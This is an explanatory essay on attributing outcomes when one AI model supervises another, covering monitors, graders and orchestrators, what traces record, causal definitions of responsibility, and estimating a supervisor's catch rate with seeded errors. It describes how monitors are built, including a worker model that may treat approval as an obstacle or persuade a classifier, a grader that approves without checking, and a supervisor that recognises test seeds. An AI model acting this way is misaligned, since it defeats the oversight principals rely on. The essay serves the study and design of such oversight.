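# Attributing outcomes when one AI model supervises another

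## How one AI model supervises another, and what the human sees

An AI agent is a large language model that runs in a loop and calls tools, such as a web browser, a command line or a payment system, until it has finished a task. Developers often have a second model supervise the first by approving its actions, checking its results or deciding what it does next. When the combined system produces a good or bad outcome, the person who ordered the work may want to know which model was responsible, but often sees little more than the outcome.

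The principal is the human or organisation the system works for. The worker is the model that carries out the task, and the supervisor is the model that oversees it. A monitor or verifier is a supervisor that checks the worker's actions or outputs and can pass, flag, replace or block them. An orchestrator is a supervisor that divides a task, assigns the parts to workers and combines their results. An attribution is the claim that a given component was responsible for an outcome, or for a stated share of it. Usage varies. In *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026) call the supervising model the principal because it delegates to the workers below it, which leaves no separate word for the human at the top.

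### Why people delegate the checking

The most obvious reason to have a model do the supervising is volume. A coding agent that must ask before each risky command asks dozens or hundreds of times a day, and people stop reading the requests. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of those commands are probably harmless, so Anthropic also tested whether people would catch dangerous ones. It hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one prompt with a plainly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while a model that reviewed the same commands blocked 89%. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after fifty or more prompts.

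This is a company's test of its own product, and the testers worked in a practice environment with nothing of their own at risk. An engineer responsible for a live database may well do better than these testers. Anthropic still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to production systems.

OpenAI gives similar reasons for the reviewer model in Codex, its coding agent. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the reduction in interruptions with a snapshot of 10,000 actions. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside a sandbox, a restricted area where the agent may act freely. Without the reviewer, the other 720 would each have interrupted a person. The reviewer approved 713 of them and refused 7, and only 3 of the refusals ended with a question to the user. The paper also argues that the worker may treat an approval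 step as an obstacle, because its training and instructions push it towards finishing the task, while a separate model can have the single job of deciding whether an action should run.

*Orchestrating Human-AI Teams* (Masters, Vellanki and colleagues, 2025) describes the human's new position as "on the loop". The human sets goals and keeps general oversight, while a manager model runs the work from moment to moment. The human no longer answers the prompts or sees them.

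### What a trace contains

After a run, the principal can learn how the system reached its result only from the trace, the recorded sequence of the run's inputs, outputs, tool calls and results. Some traces record much more than others. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a collection of unusually full ones in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*. Each trace begins with the task, the list of agents with their instructions and tools, and the design of the system. It then records, for each step, which component acted, the complete input it received, its output and the raw log of any tool it called.

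Many logs keep only the outputs. Chen and colleagues examined 184 failed runs from an earlier, output-only collection and judged that in at least 21% of them a developer could not reliably say which component had failed. For example, if a worker searched for the wrong company, the output shows the wrong search, but a developer needs the input to tell whether the supervisor had asked for it. Even a full trace records only what went into a model and what came out. It leaves out the computation in between and, in many products, the model's private reasoning.

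### A monitor that approves actions before they run

In Claude Code's auto mode, the worker first writes a tool call, for example a shell command. Fixed rules allow harmless calls, such as reading a file or editing one inside the project folder. The rest go to a classifier, which is itself a language model. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the classifier receives only the user's messages and the worker's tool calls. The developers remove the worker's prose so that the worker cannot persuade the classifier to approve a call, and they remove tool results because a web page or file may contain planted instructions.

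The call runs if the classifier allows it. If the call is blocked, then instead of the tool's result the worker receives a refusal, the reason for it, and an instruction to find a safer way. After three refusals in a row, or twenty in a session, the system stops the worker and escalates to the human.

The classifier's narrow view makes it harder to assign responsibility later. If the worker cancels a computing job whose name the user never mentioned, the classifier cannot determine whether the worker looked the name up or made it up. The reviewer in Codex receives more information. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, it gets a compact transcript that includes the worker's visible messages and tool outputs but not the worker's hidden reasoning, and it can run read-only checks. It returns a rationale with each decision, and Codex keeps the transcripts of these reviews by default.

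If a run has no refusals, the monitor may have examined the actions and allowed them, or the rules may never have sent them to the monitor, as with the 9,280 sandboxed actions in OpenAI's snapshot. In OpenAI's internal use, the worker found an acceptable alternative after more than half of all refusals. Those outcomes are hard to attribute to one model, because the worker chose the alternative itself but only after the monitor had blocked its first choice.

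### A verifier that reviews finished work

A verifier comes in later, when there is a product to inspect. *Outcomes* (Nowicki and Bhat, 2026) demonstrates one on Anthropic's platform for running agents. A writer model drafts a one-page brief on the economics of fast-charging stations for electric cars. The platform then starts a grader, which is the same model with the same tools but a fresh context. The grader has the brief and a written rubric, but not the writer's reasoning. It can pass the brief or return a list of gaps, but it cannot edit the brief itself. The writer revises until the brief passes or reaches the limit on rounds. The event log records each verdict with its explanation.

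In their run, the first draft failed on two of seven topics because it gave no figure for one cost category and took an operator's net loss from a news article. The second draft took the loss from a press release filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, but the rubric required the annual or quarterly report. The third draft passed.

A principal who opens only the final file sees a sound brief and no sign of the two rejected drafts. Even with the log, it is hard to assign credit. The writer found the right document after the grader rejected the wrong one. But Nowicki and Bhat attribute both rejections to the rubric, which included a distinction missing from the original task. If they are right, much of the credit belongs to the human who wrote the rubric. They also warn that a grader will approve everything by default. Given a vague criterion, it can skim the draft and write a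 sentence confirming that the topic is there, without opening any sources.

Some verifiers cannot block the work they check. OpenAI's code reviewer comments on a proposed change, and the author decides what to do. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) reports that the reviewer commented on 36% of the changes written entirely by Codex, and that 46% of those comments led the author to alter the code. When a bug turns up later, it matters whether the reviewer missed it or flagged it to an author who did nothing, but the merged code is the same in both cases.

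### An orchestrator that assigns work and combines results

Magentic-One, a Microsoft Research system from late 2024, is old by the standards of the field, but its design is well documented, and Chen and colleagues still took 149 of their 380 traces from it in 2026. Of those 149 runs, 91 had failed. *Magentic-One* (Fourney, Bansal and colleagues, 2024) describes two nested loops.

In the outer loop the orchestrator writes a task ledger, which lists the facts it has, the facts to look up or work out, and its educated guesses. From this and a description of each team member it draws up a plan. The workers are a web-browsing agent, a file reader, a programmer and a terminal that executes code. In the inner loop the orchestrator answers five questions at every step and records the answers in a progress ledger:

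- Is the request complete?
- Is the team repeating itself?
- Is it making progress?
- Which agent should act next?
- What instruction should that agent get?

A counter rises whenever the team loops or stalls. Once the counter passes two, the orchestrator reflects on what went wrong, rewrites the ledger and the plan, and clears every worker's memory of the run. At the end, the orchestrator reviews the whole transcript and writes the answer, or its best guess if the team has not found one.

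The orchestrator works largely from reports. Fourney and colleagues compare its exchanges with the browsing agent to telephone technical support, where the person who knows what to do cannot touch the machine. The manager model that Masters and colleagues define is similarly limited, since it sees the plan and the messages but may have to use an action to inspect a worker's logs.

The orchestrator has power over almost everything, which makes attribution harder here than with a monitor. If a worker faithfully follows a bad instruction, the bad result originates with the orchestrator. A correct final answer may also come from the orchestrator, which can fall back on a guess it wrote in the ledger before any worker acted. The principal gets the answer and a trace, and the ledgers in that trace make it at least possible to check where the answer came from.

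*Magentic-UI* (2025), a successor from the same line of work, has the user approve the plan and every later revision. People do seem to read plans. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of plans, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. But a user who approves a bad plan may be partly to blame for the outcome.

### A chain of reviewers

Claude Code also uses several supervisors in sequence. A probe first screens what the worker reads for planted instructions and adds a warning if it finds any. Proposed actions then go to a fast classifier, which makes a yes-or-no decision and errs towards blocking. A slower second stage reasons about the actions the first stage flags and can allow them. The human gets involved last, after repeated refusals.

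Anthropic published error rates by stage. On 10,000 ordinary actions, the first stage alone would have wrongly blocked 8.5%, and the full chain wrongly blocked 0.4%. On 52 real actions that had gone beyond what the user wanted, the first stage missed 6.6% and the full chain missed 17%. Since the second stage examines only flagged actions, the difference of about ten percentage points must come from dangerous actions that the first stage flagged and the second allowed. With only 52 cases, the exact size of this difference is uncertain. A trace that recorded only the chain's final verdict would not show which stage missed these actions.

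Further checks apply when the worker passes part of its job to a subordinate agent. One classifier reviews the assignment before it is sent and can refuse it. Another reviews the subordinate's full history of actions when the results come back, but can only attach a warning. The first check exists because the worker's instruction appears in the subordinate's session as the user's message, so anything it orders looks as if the human had authorised it. Someone reading only the subordinate's trace could also easily mistake the worker's orders for the human's.

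### An invented example: the refund desk

Suppose an online shop uses a worker model to handle complaints. When the worker decides that a customer should get a refund, it submits one to a supervisor model, which either approves it, and the shop pays, or blocks it. The worker is right if the shop's policy entitles the customer to the money, and wrong otherwise. The shop's owner is the principal, and looks at the bank statement and the complaints.

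| | Supervisor passes the refund | Supervisor stops the refund |
|---|---|---|
| **Worker right** | A correct payment goes out. | False alarm: a customer with a good claim gets nothing. |
| **Worker wrong** | The shop pays money it did not owe. Both models have erred. | Catch: no money goes out, and the statement shows nothing. |

Suppose one supervisor compares every refund with the order record and stops all the wrong ones, while another approves everything. When a customer has a good claim, both let the refund through, and the owner sees the same sum go to the same person on the same day. Let *f* be the chance that a supervisor stops a correct refund and *c* its catch rate, the share of wrong refunds that it stops. A correct refund goes out with probability 1 − *f*, which does not depend on *c*. The owner therefore cannot tell the careful supervisor from the useless one by examining a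 single correct refund, however closely.

The right-hand column is also ambiguous, because both of its cells show up as an absence of payment. Complaints only partly help to tell them apart, because people with bad claims complain too.

A trace helps somewhat. If it records tool calls, the owner can see whether the supervisor opened the order record before approving. A bare sentence of approval is much less useful, for the reason Nowicki and Bhat give about lax graders. But a supervisor that opened the record may still have failed to stop a refund that contradicted it.

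The table also leaves out the case where a worker proposes different refunds because it has a supervisor. Something like this may have happened in Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), in which a model called Claudius ran a small office store. In the second phase, another model, Seymour Cash, became its manager and ruled on its requests to treat customers leniently. Discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half, but the manager approved such requests about eight times as often as it refused them, refunds tripled, and store credits doubled. The shop began to make money, but over the same period Claudius had also received newer underlying models, better tools and stricter procedures. Anthropic guesses that the profit may have come in spite of the manager. Because so much changed at once, the accounts alone could not show what effect the manager had.

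### What an attribution is for

The owner of the refund desk might ask which model was responsible for a wrong refund in order to fix the system. Chen and colleagues treat attribution as a stage of debugging that should identify a particular component at a particular step. Perhaps the worker had read an outdated policy, or perhaps the supervisor had no access to the order history. Fixing either problem might have prevented the loss. Chen and colleagues assign the failure to a verifier that should have caught a recoverable error and did not, even though the worker erred first. This is one of several competing definitions, and a developer could accept the result and still find the worker easier to fix.

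Which component to trust with future refunds is a separate question. The owner may want to drop the supervisor or let the worker pay small sums unchecked, but one incident provides little evidence for making either decision. Anthropic's comparison of human and model reviewers provided relevant evidence for such a choice because the experimenters had planted the dangerous commands themselves and knew the right decision.

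The last purpose is to hold someone answerable, whether the shop, the vendor of the model, or whoever wrote the supervisor's instructions. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (Solozobov, 2026) distinguishes evidence that a procedure took place from evidence that lets an outsider reconstruct a decision and judge whether it was adequate. The record it proposes covers six things: the decision's context, its logic, the boundaries between the systems involved, indicators of quality, any human override, and timing. A log that permits an exact rerun can still fall short if it does not show whether the system had the right data. The paper concludes that systems of delegating agents do not fully supply any of the six, though this is a conceptual analysis and not yet an empirical finding. At the refund desk, a line reading "approved" would prove that the supervisor ran, but a customer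 or a court would also need to know what information the supervisor had and who had decided that this was enough.

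## What it means to say which component caused an outcome

Suppose the supervisor at the refund desk approves a $40 refund that the shop did not owe, and the owner concludes that the supervisor was responsible. This could be a claim about causal contribution (the approval helped cause the payment), fault (the supervisor did not follow its instructions), or liability (the company that supplied the supervisor should bear the loss).

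A model can contribute to an outcome, be at fault, or create a liability for someone, and each of these can be true without the others. Suppose a warehouse clerk has recorded a delivered parcel as lost. The worker model reads the record, applies the shop's policy correctly and submits a refund, and the supervisor model checks the refund against the same record and approves it. Either model could have prevented the payment by refusing, so both contributed to it, but neither was at fault. If the supervisor instead approves a refund without opening the record, and the shop happens to owe the money, the supervisor is at fault but has caused no loss. The shop may be liable to a customer with a valid claim whichever model rejected it, even if nobody was careless. Liability depends on contracts and law, and it falls on a person or an organisation because a model has no money to pay with.

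### But-for causes

A but-for cause is an event without which the outcome would not have happened. To see where this test helps, suppose the shop owes a customer $40. The worker enters either $40 or, by mistake, $400. The supervisor either checks the amount against the order record or approves the payment without looking. If it checks and the amount is wrong, it stops the payment. The owner wants to know why the shop did or did not overpay.

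If the worker enters $400 and the supervisor does not look, the shop overpays. It would not have overpaid if the worker had entered $40 or if the supervisor had looked. The worker's entry and the supervisor's failure to look are therefore both but-for causes, so the owner cannot use the but-for test to single out one of them.

Suppose the worker correctly enters $40, the supervisor checks it, and the shop does not overpay. If the worker had entered $400, the supervisor would have stopped it, and if the supervisor had not looked, the amount would still have been right. So neither model's action was a but-for cause of the good outcome. Philosophers call such an outcome overdetermined, because more than one thing was enough to secure it.

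Which component caused an outcome depends on how the owner describes the outcome. If the outcome is "the customer received $40", the worker's entry is a but-for cause, because the supervisor would have stopped the payment if the worker had entered $400.

Overdetermination is common. Chockler and Halpern's *Responsibility and Blame* gives the example of a candidate who wins an election 11–0. No single vote is a but-for cause of the win, since the candidate would have won without it, but it would be odd to conclude that the votes did not contribute to the win.

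### The structural account and degrees of responsibility

The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl proposed a more permissive definition of cause that covers these cases. It starts from a model made of variables and equations that describe how some variables affect others. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) gives the example of a forest fire. If either lightning or a dropped match alone is enough to start the fire, the fire variable equals the maximum of the lightning and match variables. If the wood is so wet that the fire needs both, it equals the minimum.

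For the refund, let *W* be 1 if the worker enters the right amount and 0 if it does not. Let *S* be 1 if the supervisor checks the amount and 0 if it does not, and let *G* be 1 if the shop avoids overpaying. Then

*G* = max(*W*, *S*).

An overpayment happens only if the worker makes an error and the supervisor misses it, so either of them can prevent it. To work out what would have happened if the supervisor had not checked, we set *S* to 0 and leave the equation for *G* unchanged.

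In Chockler and Halpern's statement of the definition, an event is a cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions:

- The event and the outcome both happened.
- Under some contingency, meaning some setting of other variables, changing the event would change the outcome. As a safeguard, the outcome must still occur under that contingency if the event stays as it was, even if one also puts variables on the path from the event to the outcome back to their actual values.
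- The cause contains no superfluous parts.

Each vote in the 11–0 election now counts as a cause, because it would have been decisive if five of the other voters had switched sides. Chockler and Halpern define a component's degree of responsibility as 1/(*k* + 1), where *k* is the smallest number of other changes needed to make the component critical, meaning that changing it alone would then change the outcome. Each vote in the 11–0 election has degree 1/6, and each winning vote in a 6–5 election has degree 1. An event that is not a cause has degree 0.

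In the overpayment, the worker's error is already critical because correcting it alone would have prevented the loss. So *k* is 0 and the degree is 1/(0 + 1) = 1. The supervisor's miss also has degree 1, for the same reason. In the good outcome, the worker's correct entry becomes critical only if we suppose that the supervisor did not check. That is one change, so the degree is 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2. The supervisor's check also has degree 1/2, because it becomes critical only if we suppose that the worker entered $400.

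| Worker's entry | Supervisor | Outcome | Worker's degree | Supervisor's degree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Does not check | Overpayment | 1 | 1 |
| Wrong | Checks | No overpayment | 0 | 1 |
| Right | Does not check | No overpayment | 1 | 0 |
| Right | Checks | No overpayment | 1/2 | 1/2 |

These degrees add up to different totals, 2 for the overpayment and 11/6 for the 11–0 vote, so an owner could not use them directly to split a loss. They also fall as a system becomes more redundant. With a correct worker and three supervisors that all check, each component has degree 1/4 for the good outcome. If all four fail, each has degree 1 for the loss. Chockler and Halpern suggest using low degrees as a sign that a system tolerates faults. According to *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* (2016), the measure also matches, at least qualitatively, how people allocate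 responsibility.

### Credit for a check that was never needed

Half the credit may still seem too much for a supervisor that looked at a correct amount and changed nothing. Bogus prevention, a well-known case in the literature on causation, has the same structure. An assassin decides not to poison a victim's coffee, a bodyguard puts an antidote in it anyway, and the victim survives. *Graded Causation and Defaults* (2013) reports that Halpern and Pearl's original definition counts both the assassin's restraint and the antidote as causes of the survival. The paper disagrees about the antidote. *Causality & Control Flow* (2019) objects that the antidote was irrelevant to what actually happened.

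One solution is to use a more detailed model, as *Appropriate Causal Models and the Stability of Causation* (2014) does by adding a variable for whether the antidote neutralises any poison. For the refund, let *N* be 1 if the supervisor stops a wrong amount, so that *G* = max(*W*, *N*). In the actual run, *N* was 0 because there was no wrong amount to stop. The supervisor's check matters only if we suppose that the worker entered $400. But the safeguard in the definition then requires the outcome to stay good when *N* is reset to its actual value of 0, and the outcome turns bad instead. The supervisor's degree therefore falls from 1/2 to 0. The worker's rises to 1 because, with *N* held at 0, the outcome depends only on the worker's entry.

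One might object that this calculation relies on an unreasonable contingency, in which the supervisor checks a wrong amount and fails to stop it. Chockler and Halpern consider a version of the definition that excludes such contingencies. Under that version, the worker's degree returns to 1/2 and the supervisor's stays at 0.

*Graded Causation and Defaults* instead counts a contingency only if it is at least as normal as what actually happened. Poisoning coffee is not normal, so neither the assassin nor the bodyguard caused the survival. By the same reasoning, neither the worker nor the supervisor would get credit for the good refund. However, the paper mentions that some readers thought poisoning was quite typical for an assassin. The same difficulty arises with a worker that often enters wrong amounts, because its errors are hardly abnormal.

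*A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (2015) revises the definition so that many everyday causes become parts of a larger cause. In the simple refund model, the correct entry and the check would together form one cause. Halpern admits in the paper that he knows of no convincing way to argue that any definition is the right one, and that he can at most show that a definition is useful.

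The supervisor's half share depends heavily on the choice of definition and causal model. Halpern sees the dependence on a model as an advantage because it makes people argue about which model describes the world better. If the owner wants to know what happened in this run, the more detailed model seems better, since the supervisor stopped nothing. If the owner is deciding whether to keep the supervisor, the causes of one good outcome don't help much, and it matters more what the supervisor would have done with a wrong amount.

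A causal model can also leave out the cause. Halpern points out that a model without a variable for smoking cannot show that smoking caused a case of lung cancer. Similarly, a model with variables only for the worker and the supervisor cannot show that the owner's vague instructions caused the supervisor's miss.

### Fault and what a component should have known

Chockler and Halpern's definitions deliberately leave out an agent's intentions and the alternatives open to it. To assign fault, we therefore also need a statement of what each component was required to do. At the refund desk, this would be the shop's policy and the two models' instructions.

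What a component knew also matters. Chockler and Halpern define an agent's degree of blame as its expected degree of responsibility, given what it believed before it acted. In their example, ten marksmen fire at a prisoner. Only one has a live bullet, and none of them knows which. The marksman with the live bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1, and the others have 0. If each thinks he is as likely as the others to have it, each has a degree of blame of 1/10.

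Suppose the worker submits a $400 refund because the customer asked for that amount. Based on its input, there was a 20% chance that the amount was wrong and, independently, a 10% chance that the supervisor would not check. Submitting the refund causes an overpayment only if both are true, in which case the worker's degree of responsibility is 1, so its degree of blame is 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02. But perhaps the worker should have opened the order record, which listed $40. It would then have known the amount was wrong, so its degree of blame rises to 0.1. Chockler and Halpern make the same distinction for a doctor who gives a patient a fatal drug without knowing its side effects. The doctor's blame may be zero given what she knew but high given what she should have known.

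Awkwardly, if the supervisor improves and misses only one wrong refund in a hundred, the worker's degree of blame falls from 0.1 to 0.01, even though the worker has done exactly the same thing.

### Two definitions of the responsible step

To name a single component and step, developers need a rule for choosing among several causes. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin et al., 2025) proposes one and introduces Who&When, a dataset of failed runs. Under this rule, a mistake is a decisive error if correcting it would have turned the failed run into a success. To test a mistake, one keeps the earlier steps, replaces the mistaken action with a correct one, and adjusts the later steps so that they are correct too. If a run contains several decisive errors, the earliest counts as the cause of the failure.

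For TraceElephant, their collection of full traces, Chen and colleagues look for the earliest step at which failure becomes inevitable. If a later verifier or orchestrator is explicitly assigned to catch an error, the run is still recoverable, and the responsible step is the one where that component misses the error.

The two rules disagree about this invented trace, in which the shop pays a refund it does not owe:

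| Step | What happens | Would correcting this step have saved the run? | Could the run still succeed after this step? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The worker reads a complaint about a missing parcel. | No mistake to correct | Yes |
| 2 | The worker writes that the order record shows a lost parcel. It has not opened the record, which shows a delivery. | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | The worker submits a refund for the lost parcel. | Yes | Yes |
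| 4 | The supervisor, whose instructions are to check every refund against the record, approves without opening it. | Yes | No |
| 5 | The payment tool sends the money. | No mistake to correct | No |

The Who&When and TraceElephant rules give different answers from the same facts in the trace. The worker is responsible under the Who&When rule, because step 2 is the earliest mistake whose correction would have made the run succeed, but the supervisor is responsible under the TraceElephant rule, because failure becomes inevitable only at step 4.

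Both rules are less precise than they look. The result of the Who&When test depends heavily on how much one may change the later steps. Suppose the worker had also misspelt the customer's name at step 1, with no effect on anything else. If one corrects the spelling and every later step, the run succeeds, so the misspelling counts as the decisive error. Zhang and colleagues presumably did not intend this. In practice, their annotators had to pick out the most severe mistakes, which may not be the earliest.

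*HPFA* (Zhu, Lai and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by letting the model generate the later steps afresh. It looks for the earliest step where some replacement could have rescued the outcome, and describes choosing the earliest as a convention. The formula does not require that step to contain a mistake, so in the trace above it could select step 1 simply because the worker might have opened the order record while reading the complaint.

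Chen and colleagues describe the TraceElephant rule as depending on each component's role, but their formula has no term for duty. It tests only whether every feasible continuation of the run ends in failure. If the supervisor always approves, no feasible continuation avoids the payment once the worker has submitted the refund, so the formula places the failure at step 3 and the worker is responsible. Under this formula, a supervisor that sometimes catches errors would be responsible for missing this one, but a supervisor that never catches any would not. The rule as stated in words gives the more sensible answer because it takes into account what the supervisor was supposed to do.

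Some methods mix the two rules. In *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) formally adopt the Who&When definition, but they prompt the model that makes the final attribution to prefer the first step that makes recovery hard or impossible over the earliest deviation. They also excuse an error if a later step actually corrects it, whereas Chen and colleagues don't consider an error decisive while a component with the duty to correct it still could.

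### Does adding a supervisor clear the worker?

A serious objection to the duty-based rule is that it can clear a worker whose conduct has not changed. If the shop had no supervisor, the worker in the trace would be responsible for the loss. If the shop adds a careless supervisor, responsibility moves to the supervisor, even though the worker invents the same fact in the same way. A worker could therefore invent facts every day and never be held responsible for a failure. With three reviewers in a row, responsibility would move to the last one that missed the error.

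The best reply is that the rule identifies where the system should have recovered from a mistake and did not, without approving the worker's conduct. Designers add verifiers because they expect workers to make mistakes, and knowing about a missed check helps a developer repair the system. The worker's invention is still a fault, and it is still a but-for cause with degree of responsibility 1, with or without the supervisor.

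This reply works as long as people read the attribution as identifying where the system missed a chance to recover. It does not justify counting such attributions to decide whether to trust the worker more.

The earliest-error rule has the opposite problem. A supervisor can miss an error only after the worker has made it, so under the rule the worker is responsible whenever correcting its error would have saved the run. A supervisor that misses a hundred such errors is responsible for none of them. An owner could avoid both problems by recording, for each failure, which component introduced the error and which had the duty to stop it. The drawback is that many failures will then be attributed to two components.

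### Repeated loops

When agents get stuck repeating themselves, as they often do, the earliest mistake may be less informative than how each component responded to failure. Wang and colleagues have a separate rule for these cases, which holds the planner (usually the orchestrator) responsible if it keeps issuing essentially the same instruction despite repeated signs of failure, and the executor responsible if it keeps producing bad results even though the planner changes its strategy sensibly.

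Wang and colleagues illustrate each half of the rule with a case. In the first, the planner asks for information about version 2 of something. The browsing agent reports that version 1 is obsolete and supplies a link to version 2, but the planner keeps sending it to look into version 1. The browsing agent eventually gives a wrong answer based on version 1, and they hold the planner responsible. In the second, the planner asks for a self-service printing shop in a certain area that is open 24 hours. The browsing agent ignores the self-service requirement and returns an unsuitable shop. The planner notices and restates the requirements, but the browsing agent makes a similar mistake. They hold the browsing agent, which is the executor, responsible.

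The printing case does not fit the rule well. The planner was right about what had gone wrong, but restating the same requirements is hardly a new strategy, and arguably it should have tried something else after the first failure. The rule is also unclear when the planner changes its strategy but every new strategy is bad, or when the information does not exist.

The distinction is still useful. Suppose an orchestrator at the refund desk tells the worker to find an order by the customer's name, and the search returns two people. If the orchestrator repeats the instruction five times, it is mostly at fault. If it switches to the order number and then to the email address, but the worker keeps searching by name, the worker is at fault.

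### Whether a monitor that does nothing causes anything

On the structural account, a monitor can cause a loss by failing to act, even if it produces no output. Suppose a monitor lets refunds proceed unless it blocks them, and it misses a wrong one. "Did not stop the refund" is a value of a variable like any other, so the omission is a but-for cause of the loss if stopping the refund would have prevented it.

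Many other omissions pass the same test. The payment tool did not refuse the transfer, and the owner did not look at the screen in time. Halpern (2008), in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures*, deals with similar problems by adding defaults to the causal model. One default is that doctors do not treat patients who are not assigned to them. If a patient goes untreated, the assigned doctor's omission stands out as a cause, while the other doctors have done what doctors normally do. This suggests testing whether a monitor departed from its default. A monitor instructed to check every refund does so when it skips one, but a payment tool that sends every transfer it receives does not.

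The test agrees with common sense, but it makes duty part of the definition of cause. An owner who then argued that the monitor was at fault because it caused the loss would be reasoning in a circle, since its failure to raise an alert counted as a cause only because it had a duty to raise one. It seems clearer to separate cause from fault by first listing the components that could have prevented the loss and then asking which of them were supposed to prevent it.

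Attribution also depends on whether the monitor had a chance to act. If the shop's rules send small refunds straight to payment, the monitor never receives them, just as Claude Code's fixed rules let harmless commands bypass its monitor. In that case, whoever wrote the rule made the decision that let the refund through. If the monitor receives the refund but can only attach a comment, the lack of a comment is a but-for cause only if a comment would have changed the outcome.

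A supervisor can cause a good outcome without stopping anything. Suppose the worker enters amounts carefully only because it has read in its instructions that a supervisor will check them, and would otherwise have entered $400. The causal model then needs an arrow from the supervisor to the worker. Removing the supervisor would lead to an overpayment, so its presence is a but-for cause of the good outcome, with degree 1 instead of 1/2 or 0. The trace would show the same correct amount and approval if the supervisor had made no difference.

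## When outcome rates reveal how good each component is

The owner of the refund desk can learn little about either model from a single refund, but with thousands of refunds, the owner can measure rates. The most obvious is the harm rate, the share of submitted refunds that the shop paid without owing them. The owner wants to know how much of this rate comes from the worker's mistakes and how much from the supervisor's failure to stop them.

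Let *p* be the worker's error rate, the share of its refunds that are wrong, and let *d* be the supervisor's catch rate. A refund does harm only if the worker gets it wrong and the supervisor lets it through, so

harm rate = *p*(1 − *d*).

Suppose that out of 1,000 refunds, a shop's worker gets 100 wrong and the supervisor catches 80 of those errors, leaving 20 harms. At a second shop, the worker gets only 20 out of 1,000 wrong and the supervisor catches none of them. Both shops have a harm rate of 2%. If the workers carried on as before, switching off the supervisor would raise the first shop's harms from 20 to 100 but leave the second's unchanged.

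A quantity is identifiable if the available observations, given enough of them, determine it uniquely. Here the harm rate is identifiable, but *p* and *d* are not. A harm rate of 2% fits any error rate from 2% to 100%, as long as the catch rate rises to match, and observing a million more refunds would only make the 2% estimate more precise. Outside knowledge can narrow the range. If the owner is sure that the supervisor catches between 50% and 90% of errors, *p* must lie between 4% and 20%. To narrow it further, the owner has to observe something other than the harm rate.

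### Counting what the supervisor stops

The easiest addition is a count of flags, meaning refunds that the supervisor stops. Suppose a person checks every flag against the order record, and the owner eventually learns of every harm. If the owner counts 80 correct flags and 20 harms, the worker made 100 errors in 1,000 refunds, so *p* is 10% and *d* is 80%. At the second shop there are no flags and 20 harms, so *p* is 2% and *d* is 0.

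Both conditions matter. If the supervisor also stops 2% of the correct refunds, the first shop has 18 false alarms and 98 flags in total. An owner who didn't check the flags would count 98 catches and 20 harms, and conclude that *p* is about 12% and *d* is 83%. The false alarms would make the worker look worse and the supervisor look better.

The second condition is harder to meet, because a customer who receives too much money has no reason to complain. If half of the 20 harms go undiscovered, the owner counts 80 catches and 10 harms, and calculates a catch rate of 80/90, or 89%. The overestimate is larger for a worse supervisor. If a supervisor catches only 50 of the 100 errors and half of the other 50 are discovered, its catch rate appears to be 67%. If no harms are discovered, the catch rate appears to be 100% for any supervisor that catches at least one error.

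The owner could look for unseen harms by auditing a random sample of approved refunds. But if there were no false alarms, the first shop approved 920 refunds, and 20 of them were wrong. By auditing one in ten of these refunds, the owner would find two wrong ones on average, and would find none about one time in eight.

### Seeded errors

A seeded error is one that someone inserts on purpose to test whether the supervisor catches it. Suppose the owner adds 50 wrong refunds to the queue and blocks them downstream so that none is paid. The supervisor catches 40, which suggests a catch rate of 80%. If it also catches 80 real errors in the same period, those should be about 80% of all the real errors, so the worker made roughly 80/0.8 = 100. Someone still has to check which flags are real errors, but the estimate doesn't depend on anyone discovering harm.

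Fifty seeded errors give only a rough estimate. If the supervisor catches 40 of them, its catch rate could easily be anywhere from 67% to 89%, which puts the number of real errors between about 90 and 120.

More seeds would narrow this range, but they wouldn't help if the seeds are unlike real errors. The method assumes that seeds are exactly as hard for the supervisor to catch as the worker's own mistakes, and that the supervisor doesn't recognise them as tests. If the supervisor catches 80% of the seeds but only 60% of the real errors, then 80 real catches imply 133 errors and 53 harms, whereas the owner would have estimated 20 harms.

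### Test images in baggage screening

Airports have tested human supervisors with seeded errors for decades. A system called threat image projection adds prerecorded X-ray images of guns, knives or bombs to the X-ray images of some passengers' bags. Screeners press a button when they see a threat, and the system immediately shows whether it was a projected one. *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) analysed about 1.2 million of these test images, which 728 screeners at a European airport had examined over four years.

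Buser and colleagues compared the screeners' scores with 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint in their bags. Screeners who did better on the projected images also did better in the covert tests. A score one standard deviation higher went with nearly 50% higher odds of finding the real item. But the screeners found only 79% of the items in the covert tests, lower than their hit rate on projected images. They warn that a screener who finds 90% of the projected images will probably not find 90% of actual threats.

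So the projected images are better for ranking screeners than for measuring how many threats get through. An owner who only wants to choose between two supervisors could use seeds of this quality. The calculation that turned 80 catches into 100 errors needs better seeds, because it depends on the catch rate itself. Even the 79% is an imperfect measure of the catch rate, since it partly reflects how hard the auditors made the covert tests.

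Part of the gap may come from images that look fake. Riz à Porta and colleagues (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, asked 51 screeners to rate 600 projected images. The screeners judged that 34% contained a visual artifact or an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The share was 65% when the system projected the threat onto loose items in a tray, but 8% when it projected the threat onto a bag. An earlier observational study had reported that screeners recognise some of the images because they look artificial. The concern dates back to at least 2000, when Monichetti and Snyder, in *Test and Evaluation Plan for the Laboratory Validation of X-ray Threat Image Projection*, planned to compare screeners' performance on projected and real threats for the US Federal Aviation Administration.

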